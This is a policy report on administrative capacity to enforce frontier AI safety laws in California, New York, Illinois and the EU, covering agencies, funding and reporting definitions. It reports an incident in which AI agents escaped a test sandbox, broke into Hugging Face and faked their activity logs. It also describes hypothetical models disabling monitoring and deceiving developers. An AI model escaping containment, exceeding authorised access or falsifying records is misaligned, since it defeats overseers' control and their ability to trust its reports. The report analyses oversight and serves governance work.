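# Administrative capacity for enforcing frontier AI safety laws: guidance, reporting deadlines, staffing and annual reports

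## What frontier AI safety laws ask of government agencies

Frontier AI safety laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to disclose how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to a government body. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025. New York followed in December 2025 and rewrote its law in March 2026. Illinois passed its own in July 2026. The European Union instead regulates general-purpose models in a chapter of its much broader AI Act of 2024.

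Each frontier AI safety law creates work for a public office as well as for companies. The office has to receive reports, decide which ones are urgent, find out what happened and give a public account of it. In California that office is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). In New York it is a new unit inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's banking and insurance regulator. In Illinois it is the emergency management agency, which shares the job with the Attorney General, and in the EU it is the AI Office, a part of the European Commission.

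### Why governments want the reports

A developer knows how its model did in safety tests, what it did when employees connected it to internal systems, and which safeguards failed. Outsiders cannot easily find this out, and officials mostly see what the company chooses to publish. California's legislators wrote this complaint into the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53. In the opening findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces with the rest of the statute, they acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but added that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". They also wanted incident reports to arrive quickly, because public authorities cannot respond to a dangerous new capability that they hear about months late.

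In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill than SB 53, and then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The group published its final report, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, in June 2025. SB 53 was an attempt to put the group's recommendations into law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

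People now call the group's approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, explains the reasoning. AI changes so quickly that rules written today may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed. The state therefore lets companies, which have much of the relevant expertise, design their own risk management, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies check the companies' claims, and what the state learns informs later legislation.

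All of this depends heavily on checking, and legislators removed several means of checking before SB 53 passed. The committee's list of cuts includes independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Legislators also dropped the requirement that companies publish risk assessments of internal use (a company running its own models on its own work). Cal OES gets confidential summaries instead. Any researcher can critique a published safety framework, but if Cal OES does not read the internal-use summaries critically, probably no one outside the company will.

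Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also consider SB 53 unfinished. They write that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also point out that models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and accessed external databases without authorisation, risks that were hypothetical not long ago.

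### Who and what the laws cover

The three states' laws use mostly the same terms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory template, and the definitions in the Illinois act follow California's nearly word for word.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework and send the agency summaries of the risks from internal use of their models.

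"Catastrophic risk" is much narrower in these laws than in ordinary speech. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
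- without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that gave bad medical advice would fall outside this definition, no matter how many people it harmed. The definition also excludes any risk from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form.

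Law firms' summaries of New York's definition differ slightly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the New York and California definitions as the same. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) includes an extra condition on the last item, that the evasion must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Anyone drafting guidance for New York should check the statute to resolve the difference.

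Developers must report critical safety incidents. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with or theft of its weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model). It also covers a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The EU uses different terms, a lower compute threshold and no revenue test. Its strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and Article 51 of the AI Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers must report "serious incidents", which include serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law as well as death and serious harm to health.

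### The four laws compared

Alston & Bird reports that California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), last verified on 10 November 2026.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also gives a start date of 1 January 2027, but legislators staggered the duties. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large developers must file disclosure statements from January 2027, while the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor begin in January 2028. The section on incident reports has no start date of its own, so it presumably begins with the rest of the act. The Illinois agency would then receive incident reports for a year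 without Illinois frameworks to read them against. California law partly fills this gap because it already requires large developers to publish frameworks.

| Law | In force | Who is covered | What companies file with government | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Critical safety incident reports; internal-use risk summaries, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Cal OES |
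| New York, RAISE Act (as amended March 2026) | 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Incident reports; internal-use risk summaries every three months; a disclosure statement every two years | New office within DFS |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Same thresholds | Incident reports; internal-use risk summaries; a yearly disclosure statement; redacted audit reports | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident and audit reports also go to the Attorney General |
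| EU, AI Act rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement powers from 2 August 2026; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 | Providers of models presumed to pose systemic risk (above 10^25 operations) or designated by the Commission | Notice within two weeks that a model meets the threshold; serious incident reports; technical documentation on request | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |

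The table leaves out what companies publish. In all three states, a large developer must put its safety framework on its website and, for each new frontier model, a transparency report summarising its risk assessments. None of the laws requires the company to send either document to the agency, so agency staff must collect them and check for changes.

The state laws are also vulnerable to political opposition. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois acted even though the Trump administration strongly opposed any state regulation of AI developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* nevertheless finds signs of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it.

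### The agency's duties, in order

All three state laws require the agency to set up a channel, before any incident occurs, through which both developers and members of the public can file reports. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the relevant section of the RAISE Act, lists the same four items for a report as California and Illinois: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in the other two states. The agency must also set up a separate, confidential channel for internal-use summaries and restrict access to them.

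New York and Illinois also require a register of large developers. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer must file a statement of its names, addresses, major owners and three contacts before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The office publishes a list of those who have filed and charges them for its running costs. Illinois copied the arrangement. California has no equivalent, so Cal OES has to work out which companies must report to it.

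Next, the agency has to explain the law, because a company cannot report "materially increased catastrophic risk" without some idea of what the phrase means in practice. The three states give their agencies very different powers to do this. New York's office may adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the act, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). The reporting section of SB 53 authorises Cal OES to make regulations only to designate federal rules that a developer may follow instead of California's. On other questions, Cal OES can publish guidance explaining how it reads the law, but guidance does not itself bind companies.

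Illinois also has a federal-equivalence clause, under which the agency "shall" designate at least one federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute. The substitute must require independent audits substantially equivalent to the state's own, so the agency can comply only if such a federal document exists.

Agencies have to sort, or triage, the reports they receive. In California and Illinois, the agency must review every report from a developer but may choose whether to review reports from the public, so it needs a policy on when to read them. It must also decide which reports to pass to the governor, the legislature, federal officials or other state agencies, after weighing trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Illinois gives the duty of review to both its emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Unless they agree who reads first, each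 may assume that the other is handling a report.

Legislators described the duty to investigate in the least detail. The first report on a serious incident may be only a few sentences long, filed before the company understands the cause. If the developer later learns more, it "may" file an amended report, but the reporting sections of the California and Illinois laws do not require it to answer follow-up questions. Illinois requires the disclosure statement to name a contact "responsible for receiving inquiries", which falls short of requiring a reply. New York's office is expressly allowed to make rules requiring information after an incident. The AI Office has stronger powers under the AI Act, which lets it demand documents from a provider and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model. In all three states, the Attorney General, rather than the agency, takes action against a company that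 fails to report.

Finally, the agency must publish a yearly report. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must report anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. On the same timetable, California's Department of Technology must report each year on whether the legal definitions still fit the technology, and the Attorney General must report on what whistleblowers have disclosed. New York's office starts reporting in January 2028, and the Illinois agency must deliver its first report by 1 January 2029. The New York and Illinois reports also include any recommendations for changing the law, so each combines some of what California divides among several reports.

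### What administrative capacity consists of

Administrative capacity is the legal powers, money, staff, information systems and procedures that let an agency carry out a law. A law can fail for want of any one of them, and the failures look different. These cases are invented, but each is easy to imagine under the statutes above:

- Powers: a developer reports in three sentences that its model disabled a monitoring tool, the agency asks for the logs, the developer declines, and the file closes there.
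- Money: legislators create an office and appropriate nothing for it, so reports pile up in a shared mailbox that one official checks between other jobs.
- Staff: a reviewer with no background in machine learning cannot tell deliberate evasion of monitoring from a quirk of the test environment, and marks both "medium".
- Systems: a company describes an unrepaired security weakness in an ordinary email, an intruder reads it, and from then on every developer writes the vaguest report the law allows.
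- Procedures: a report of imminent danger comes in on a Saturday, and nobody on duty has the authority to alert another agency before Monday.

Statutes can give agencies powers, and those in New York and Illinois also provide a source of money. The agencies have to build the rest of their enforcement capacity themselves, and they have little time to do it. New York's DFS has about nine months between the governor's signature on the final text of the RAISE Act and the day the law takes effect. The Illinois agency has just under six months, and Cal OES had three.

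## Choosing the agency, its powers and its funding

Legislators had no obvious candidate to administer these laws, and California, New York and the EU each chose a different kind of body. An agency brings its staff, habits and reputation to a new law, but it gets only the powers the law grants. Those powers differ far more across the three jurisdictions than the companies' duties do.

### Three designs

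California divides the work among Cal OES, the Department of Technology and the Attorney General. Cal OES receives companies' reports through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which it oversees.

Cal OES has little authority beyond receiving and reviewing reports, and the Department of Technology, which reviews the law's definitions, has even less. The department must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and other governments' standards, and it may recommend replacing the compute threshold with, for instance, a test of what models can do. But its role is purely advisory, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained in its September analysis of the bill, so an outdated definition stays in force until the Legislature changes it. Both agencies are part of the governor's administration, while voters elect the Attorney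 General separately, so no single official is responsible for whether the law works.

New York's office reports to the superintendent of DFS, whom the governor appoints. Its rulemaking authority is broad, but its enforcement authority is much narrower, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes both as broad. Under the final text from the New York State Senate, the office can consider new reporting or publication requirements that it finds would help safety and transparency, including a requirement that companies send it their safety frameworks. The office itself can fine a company only over its disclosure statement and its share of the office's costs. For everything else, it depends on the state's Attorney General, whom voters elect separately from the governor.

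The two states also differ in how a large developer can change the schedule for its quarterly internal-use summaries. Both allow another reasonable schedule, but California requires only written notice to Cal OES, while in New York the office has to agree.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission alone supervises providers of general-purpose models, through the AI Office. The office both reads incident reports and investigates them, and the Commission can fine a provider or require it to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can also adjust the reach of its supervision by amending the compute threshold, or by designating a model below it on grounds such as benchmark results or the number of business users. A scientific panel can alert it to models that the threshold misses. California's Department of Technology could only recommend changes to the reach of supervision.

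| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads incident reports | Cal OES | Office within DFS | AI Office |
| What that body can compel | The filings listed in SB 53 | The filings listed in the RAISE Act, and more if it makes rules | Documents, access to models for evaluation, corrective measures |
| What rules it can make | Recognition of federal standards | Any rules needed to implement the act | The Commission can amend thresholds and designate models |
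| Who punishes | Attorney General | Attorney General; the office for registration failures | Commission |
| Whom it answers to | Governor; yearly report to the Legislature | DFS superintendent; yearly report to the governor and legislative leaders | Commission, which answers to the European Parliament; EU courts review its decisions |
| Who pays | State taxpayers | Large developers, in shares | EU budget |

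An agency's reputation can mislead people about its powers. In January 2026 the law firm Jones Walker warned AI developers to expect from DFS the "examination intensity" that banks and insurers face under its cybersecurity rules, with detailed document requests and consent orders. DFS can treat banks that way because it licenses them, but the final RAISE Act gives it no comparable power to examine AI developers.

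According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the bill that legislators passed in June 2025 required large developers to show unredacted safety protocols to the state's homeland security division and the Attorney General, and to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and negotiated a rewrite. The final act still requires companies to keep the unredacted text for five years, but it gives no state official an express right to see it. It also creates a specialised office, which may be able to restore part of the lost inspection right through its rules.

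### How California arrived at Cal OES

California first proposed creating a new agency in SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024. Its Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance, set auditing standards, and updated by regulation which models the law covered.

SB 53 dropped the board. In the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025, the Attorney General would have done almost everything: received and reviewed incident reports, heard from whistleblowers, sued violators and, from 2027, redefined by regulation which developers counted as large. The committee proposed that the Attorney General also publish a yearly anonymised summary of all incident and whistleblower reports.

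Legislators divided these duties among three agencies in amendments dated 5 September. Cal OES took over the incident reports and the yearly summary of them, while the Attorney General remained responsible for whistleblower matters and lawsuits. An advisory review by the Department of Technology replaced the Attorney General's rulemaking. The committee's list of changes made to address opposition does not mention the move to Cal OES, so the reason for it is unclear.

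The process was rushed. The committee heard the bill six days after the amendments, and warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Its analysis misnames the new recipient, Cal OES, as the "Office of Emergency Management" in one place, and in another assigns it the job of summarising whistleblower reports as well, which the bill gave to the Attorney General.

The haste also affected funding. At a March 2026 hearing, legislators considered the governor's request for funds to carry out SB 53. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) records the administration's explanation that late amendments had kept Cal OES's costs out of the bill's fiscal analysis. The analysis did include the Attorney General's costs, so legislators voted on the bill with a fair idea of what enforcing it in court would cost but no estimate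 for reading the reports. The governor requested two positions for Cal OES and eight for the Attorney General's department for the financial year that began in July 2026. For the law's first six months, Cal OES presumably ran its reporting channels on money meant for other things.

Cal OES was a defensible choice. It coordinates the state's response to every major emergency and oversees the State Threat Assessment System and the cybersecurity centre, so it already deals with the people who would have to act on a report of danger. It is less clearly suited to judging technical evidence. Grants and disaster funding make up $2.4 billion of its $3 billion budget. Cal OES expected to finish its largest recent technology project, a replacement for the state's 911 system, in 2022 at a five-year cost of $132 million. It had spent $456.6 million by March 2026 and now expects to finish in 2030. The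 budget committee's staff complained that earlier updates from Cal OES had omitted or understated serious problems. A different division runs the 911 project, so this is weak evidence about how Cal OES will handle AI reports, but it gives legislators a reason to ask follow-up questions about the yearly summary.

### New York's office by late November 2026

DFS has named its office the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) and started to staff it. On 21 September 2026, almost six months after Hochul signed the final act, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Marc Gilman had become the office's first full-time employee, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* adds that existing DFS staff with expertise in cybersecurity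 and AI were already working on the law, and that more full-time staff would join in the following weeks and months, though the state had not said how many.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large developers then had a little over seven weeks to register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit a week after the portal opened.

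DFS has so far published guidance on what the law means. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* cites this guidance for the quarterly deadlines on internal-use summaries. It is unclear whether DIGIT will also adopt binding regulations before January. New York agencies must ordinarily allow 60 days for public comment on a proposed rule, so a rule first proposed in December would come too late unless DFS used an emergency procedure. Companies will probably make their first filings under guidance alone, and a company that disagreed with DFS's interpretation could argue for its own in court.

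Hochul has also created a research body outside DFS, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which will test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The centre gives DIGIT access to scientists it could not easily hire. However, Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. The confidential summaries of internal use, which describe models that nobody outside the company can test, would stay with DIGIT's few employees unless DFS found a lawful way to share them.

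### Should the office that reads reports also prosecute?

The main argument for separating incident reporting from enforcement is that companies will write franker reports to an office that cannot punish them. Suppose a developer's model disables a monitoring tool, which it could do only because a team skipped a check promised in the company's safety framework. The incident itself does not break the law, but skipping the check might, because a large developer can be penalised for failing to follow its own framework. If a prosecutor will read the report, the company's lawyers have good reason to describe the model's behaviour and leave out the skipped check, even though other developers could learn most from that detail.

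Aviation is the usual precedent. American pilots can send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which has no power to fine them or suspend their licences. The Federal Aviation Administration has those powers, but it generally does not punish pilots for unintentional violations if they report them.

California and New York have companies report incidents to an office other than the Attorney General, but neither law protects a company from having its own report used against it. Cal OES may pass incident reports to other state agencies, and New York's office, DIGIT, "shall consider" sending them to the Attorney General where appropriate. A careful lawyer will therefore write to either office much as she would write to the Attorney General, and the states probably get only a small part of the frankness that a separate recipient is supposed to encourage.

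Sending company reports and whistleblower reports to different offices can lose information. Suppose a Californian company sends Cal OES a three-sentence report describing an incident as mild, and the same week one of its engineers tells the Attorney General that it was far worse. The contradiction would be more useful than anything in either report alone. Under the July version of SB 53, both reports would have gone to the same office. Under the enacted law, the two offices may share reports, but neither has to check whether the other has one on the same incident, and they publish separate yearly summaries.

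The AI Office staff who receive a report can follow it up with a demand for documents, and the Commission can then impose a fine. This arrangement can move faster than one split between agencies, with less risk of losing a file. But a provider that writes to the AI Office knows that the same institution may punish it, so the EU relies more on its power to demand what the first report leaves out. A body that both receives reports and punishes providers therefore needs strong investigative powers to work. The July version of California's bill would have given the prosecutor a three-sentence report and, as far as the committee's description shows, no special power to ask for more.

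The state agencies should give the separation practical effect. Cal OES and DIGIT could each publish a policy on when they will refer a report to the Attorney General, for example when a company has concealed or falsified something, and when they will not, for example when it promptly reports an honest mistake. The policy would not bind the Attorney General unless the Attorney General and the agency signed an agreement. Cal OES and DIGIT could also share an index containing only company names and incident dates, so that staff could tell when two reports might describe the same incident without circulating confidential text.

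### Who pays

California pays for its work on SB 53 from the General Fund, the state's main pot of tax revenue, so Cal OES has to compete for that money with everything else the state pays for. Cal OES requested two positions for SB 53 and, in the same list of requests, three to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations.

To operate a frontier model in New York, a company must pay a share of the office's costs and file a disclosure statement. A large developer must renew the statement early if a frontier model changes owner or the information materially changes. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the previous five years, but a developer that is publicly traded, or whose ultimate parent is, must name only holders of 50 percent or more. An investor with 30 percent of a listed developer would therefore not appear.

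A company that fails to register faces a fine of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus an amount equal to any assessment it owes. That comes to $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to file a required document, which is also small for a company that size. The daily fine applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a disclosure, but the act never defines that term. DIGIT could fix this drafting error with a one-line rule. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work.

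The assessment covers all direct and indirect costs of administering the act, and the department divides it among large developers in "pro rata shares". The act does not specify what the shares should be proportional to, and the choice matters a great deal. Suppose that the office costs $8 million a year and four developers have registered:

| Developer (invented) | Group revenue | Frontier models | Equal shares | By revenue | By number of models |
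|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 billion | 2 | $2.0 million | $6.0 million | $1.6 million |
| B | $60 billion | 3 | $2.0 million | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| C | $30 billion | 4 | $2.0 million | $0.6 million | $3.2 million |
| D | $10 billion | 1 | $2.0 million | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |

Equal shares are simple but take the largest proportion of revenue from a company that has only just crossed the revenue threshold. Shares based on revenue would charge a conglomerate for its advertising or retail business, which creates no work for DIGIT. Shares based on the number of models follow the workload more closely, but companies would be tempted to call a new model an update of an old one. DFS would do well to set the formula by regulation before it sends the first invoice.

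Some people worry that an office funded by a few companies will hesitate to anger them. A company could put pressure on DIGIT by refusing to pay, leaving New York or disputing its bill. A company that refused to pay would still owe the money and could not lawfully operate in the state, and no large developer would give up New York's customers to save a few million dollars. The worry is justified for billing disputes. If developer A challenged its invoice under the revenue formula, three quarters of the office's budget would be in doubt. If A won, the other three developers' bills would quadruple, and they might object too.

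DFS's history suggests that fees alone do not make a regulator timid. It recovers its costs from banks and insurers in a similar way, and Jones Walker describes its cybersecurity enforcement as aggressive. But DFS can charge many banks and insurers, while DIGIT will have only a handful of developers. The office needs a reserve, or an advance from the state budget, to keep it running during a dispute with its largest payer. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state has already budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff.

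Tax funding makes an agency depend on legislators. Cal OES sends developers no invoice to dispute, but a company that dislikes its questions can lobby legislators to leave two positions out of a $3 billion budget, where hardly anyone would notice the omission. In New York, cutting DIGIT's budget would save taxpayers little because developers fund the office. On balance, New York's arrangement looks more secure, provided that the office has a fixed funding formula and a reserve.

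### The argument for a federal agency

Some critics think no state agency should do this work, and their most familiar complaint is duplication. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", so that companies would not face "50 discordant State ones". From January 2027 a developer that operates in California, New York and Illinois may have to report one incident to three states, with two different deadlines.

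Hochul argues that the states are converging, and describes New York's law as building on California's to create "a unified benchmark" (EIN Presswire, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*). The definitions nearly match, and a company that meets New York's deadline will normally meet California's too. But three agencies could still interpret the shared definitions differently, and New York's agency can add its own requirements. Cooperation would help, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. If this works, it will be an unplanned advantage of having chosen DFS, a financial regulator.

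A harder objection is that a state reviewer may be unable to check a company's own assessment of a weapons risk. If a company reports that its model gave useful help with a nerve agent, someone has to judge how much the help mattered, but much of the relevant knowledge is held in federal laboratories and some of it is classified. In his SB 1047 veto message, Newsom rejected the claim that California has no role in regulating national security risks from AI, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. But he also wanted such an approach to be based on evidence, and the first source he named was a federal body, the U.S. AI Safety Institute. A state office can quickly receive a report on a weapons risk and pass it on, but it cannot make a federal laboratory review it.

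The states' best reply to critics who prefer a federal agency is that the agency does not yet have the job. Hochul defended the RAISE Act by saying that the federal government "lags behind", and in September 2026 she was still criticising Congress for inaction. A federal statute could require the same incident reports nationwide and send them to an office with security-cleared scientists and the power to demand documents. That would be better than three small state offices, and all three state laws already provide for accepting equivalent federal rules. But if Congress overrode the state laws (preemption) without replacing them, American officials would again rely on what companies chose to tell them.

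So far preemption has not happened. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs either a court victory or an act of Congress. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* noted in spring 2026 that the law was in tension with the administration's push for comprehensive federal legislation. By late November neither route had stopped New York, which was registering developers for January. California's law had been in force for almost eleven months. The threat of preemption still makes staffing harder. DIGIT has to persuade engineers to join an office that Congress could make redundant, and Cal OES has to ask for permanent positions under a law that might be preempted.

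## Writing guidance on which incidents must be reported

Before a company reports an event, its staff must decide that it meets the legal definition of a reportable incident. This can be hard because the definitions use phrases that are new to the law. A company that is unsure also has reasons not to report. An agency can help by publishing its interpretation of the definition, with examples. An incident in July 2026 showed how much California's definition leaves open.

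### The definitions

SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident. The act, which AGORA reproduces, gives them no names, but short ones are useful:

- the weights clause covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them without permission, if death or bodily injury results;
- the catastrophe clause covers harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises;
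- the loss-of-control clause covers loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- the deception clause covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

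Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed, which leaves gaps. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model and injured nobody, the company would not have to tell Cal OES. It also would not have to report a customer who used its model to plan a single murder, because the customer controlled the model throughout and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold of more than 50.

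New York's test has the same four parts, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Since Illinois also copied California's definitions, guidance written for one state could largely serve all three.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. An incident or malfunction of an AI system counts if it "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the following:

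- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to make an incident reportable, and the word "indirectly" covers cases where a person acted on what the system produced. But some harm must have happened. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, which OpenAI signed, goes a little further. It sets a deadline for signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks and the copying of weights.

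*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its working definition includes events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. The American laws leave out near misses, except in the deception clause.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to get information that would help them pass the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board agents were using to communicate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates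 AI models, investigated with OpenAI's permission and found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* reports, and also notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's homeland security division, told California legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

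Snow was right about most of the test. Nobody has reported a death or an injury, so the weights clause and the loss-of-control clause do not apply, even though OpenAI lost control of its agents.

The catastrophe clause comes closer, because the law lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as a catastrophic risk. But the natural reading is that such a risk materialises only when it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A lawyer could argue instead that the risk materialises when the model carries out the attack, and that any resulting harm then counts because the clause itself sets no minimum. That reading would make a trivial intrusion reportable, so Cal OES would have good reason to reject it. Cal OES could also usefully state that a fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion, a rule that appears in the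 California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill.

That leaves the deception clause, where the answer is much less clear.

### The deception clause, phrase by phrase

The model has to use "deceptive techniques" against its own developer, so tricking Hugging Face would not count. Faking logs that OpenAI's staff relied on probably would. Escaping through a software flaw is harder to classify, since a model can get past a barrier without deceiving anyone. Guidance should settle whether such an escape is enough on its own. It should also make clear that the company need not prove what the model intended, because nobody can do so reliably. A more practical test is whether the model's actions left the developer's staff with a false or incomplete understanding of what it was doing.

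The next condition is that the deception happened "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Legislators made this exception because safety researchers deliberately try to provoke models into deceiving them, and companies might run fewer tests if they had to report every success. The exception is easy to misread because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, not all evaluations. Mission Local's summary describes SB 53 as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation", and the encyclopedia entry on New York's law also leaves out the words "designed to elicit".

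Those words matter in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking. If it did not also design the evaluation to test whether agents would falsify their logs, the exception does not apply. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test invites a model to defeat whatever controls it meets, including the tester's own. An agency could respond by checking the written test plan. The exception would apply if the plan named the behaviour before the run began, but not if the company described it as a purpose of the test only afterwards. The agency could also argue that behaviour is outside the context of the evaluation once it reaches a real company's systems.

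The hardest phrase to interpret is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Suppose a developer raises its estimate of the yearly chance that its model causes a billion-dollar cyberattack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 after an incident. The risk is ten times higher, which sounds material. But the increase is less than a tenth of a percentage point and adds about $900,000 a year in expected damage, which a company with billions in revenue could call immaterial. The act does not specify whether the relative or the absolute increase matters.

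An incident has to "demonstrate" increased risk. It can do this without making the model more dangerous, if it shows that the risk is higher than the developer thought. The developer's latest risk assessment is therefore a sensible baseline for judging the increase. If the assessment assumed that test environments would hold, and hundreds of agents got out of one, the assessment was wrong about an important safeguard. Guidance could treat any incident that disproves a safety claim in the latest assessment as material, which would avoid arguments about tiny probabilities.

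On these readings, the Hugging Face incident probably met the deception clause, though a company could argue otherwise in good faith. Cal OES may have reached its conclusion without knowing about the faked logs, because Snow gave his answer in early August and METR published its findings late that month. An agency that decides an incident is not reportable should reconsider when new facts come out.

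New York's law was not yet in force. If the same thing happened in January 2027, DIGIT would have to apply the same four phrases, and OpenAI's lawyers would have 72 hours to interpret them.

The EU case is easier, mainly because the Code of Practice lists cyberattacks involving a signatory's model, and this intrusion was one. It is less clear whether the intrusion meets the AI Act's own definition. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure. If the agents reached personal data, the provider may have had to report a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Diario TI reports that the systems involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The Act's duties fall on providers that put models on the EU market, so a provider might argue that they don't cover an incident involving only a prototype.

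### Why critics think California's test is too narrow

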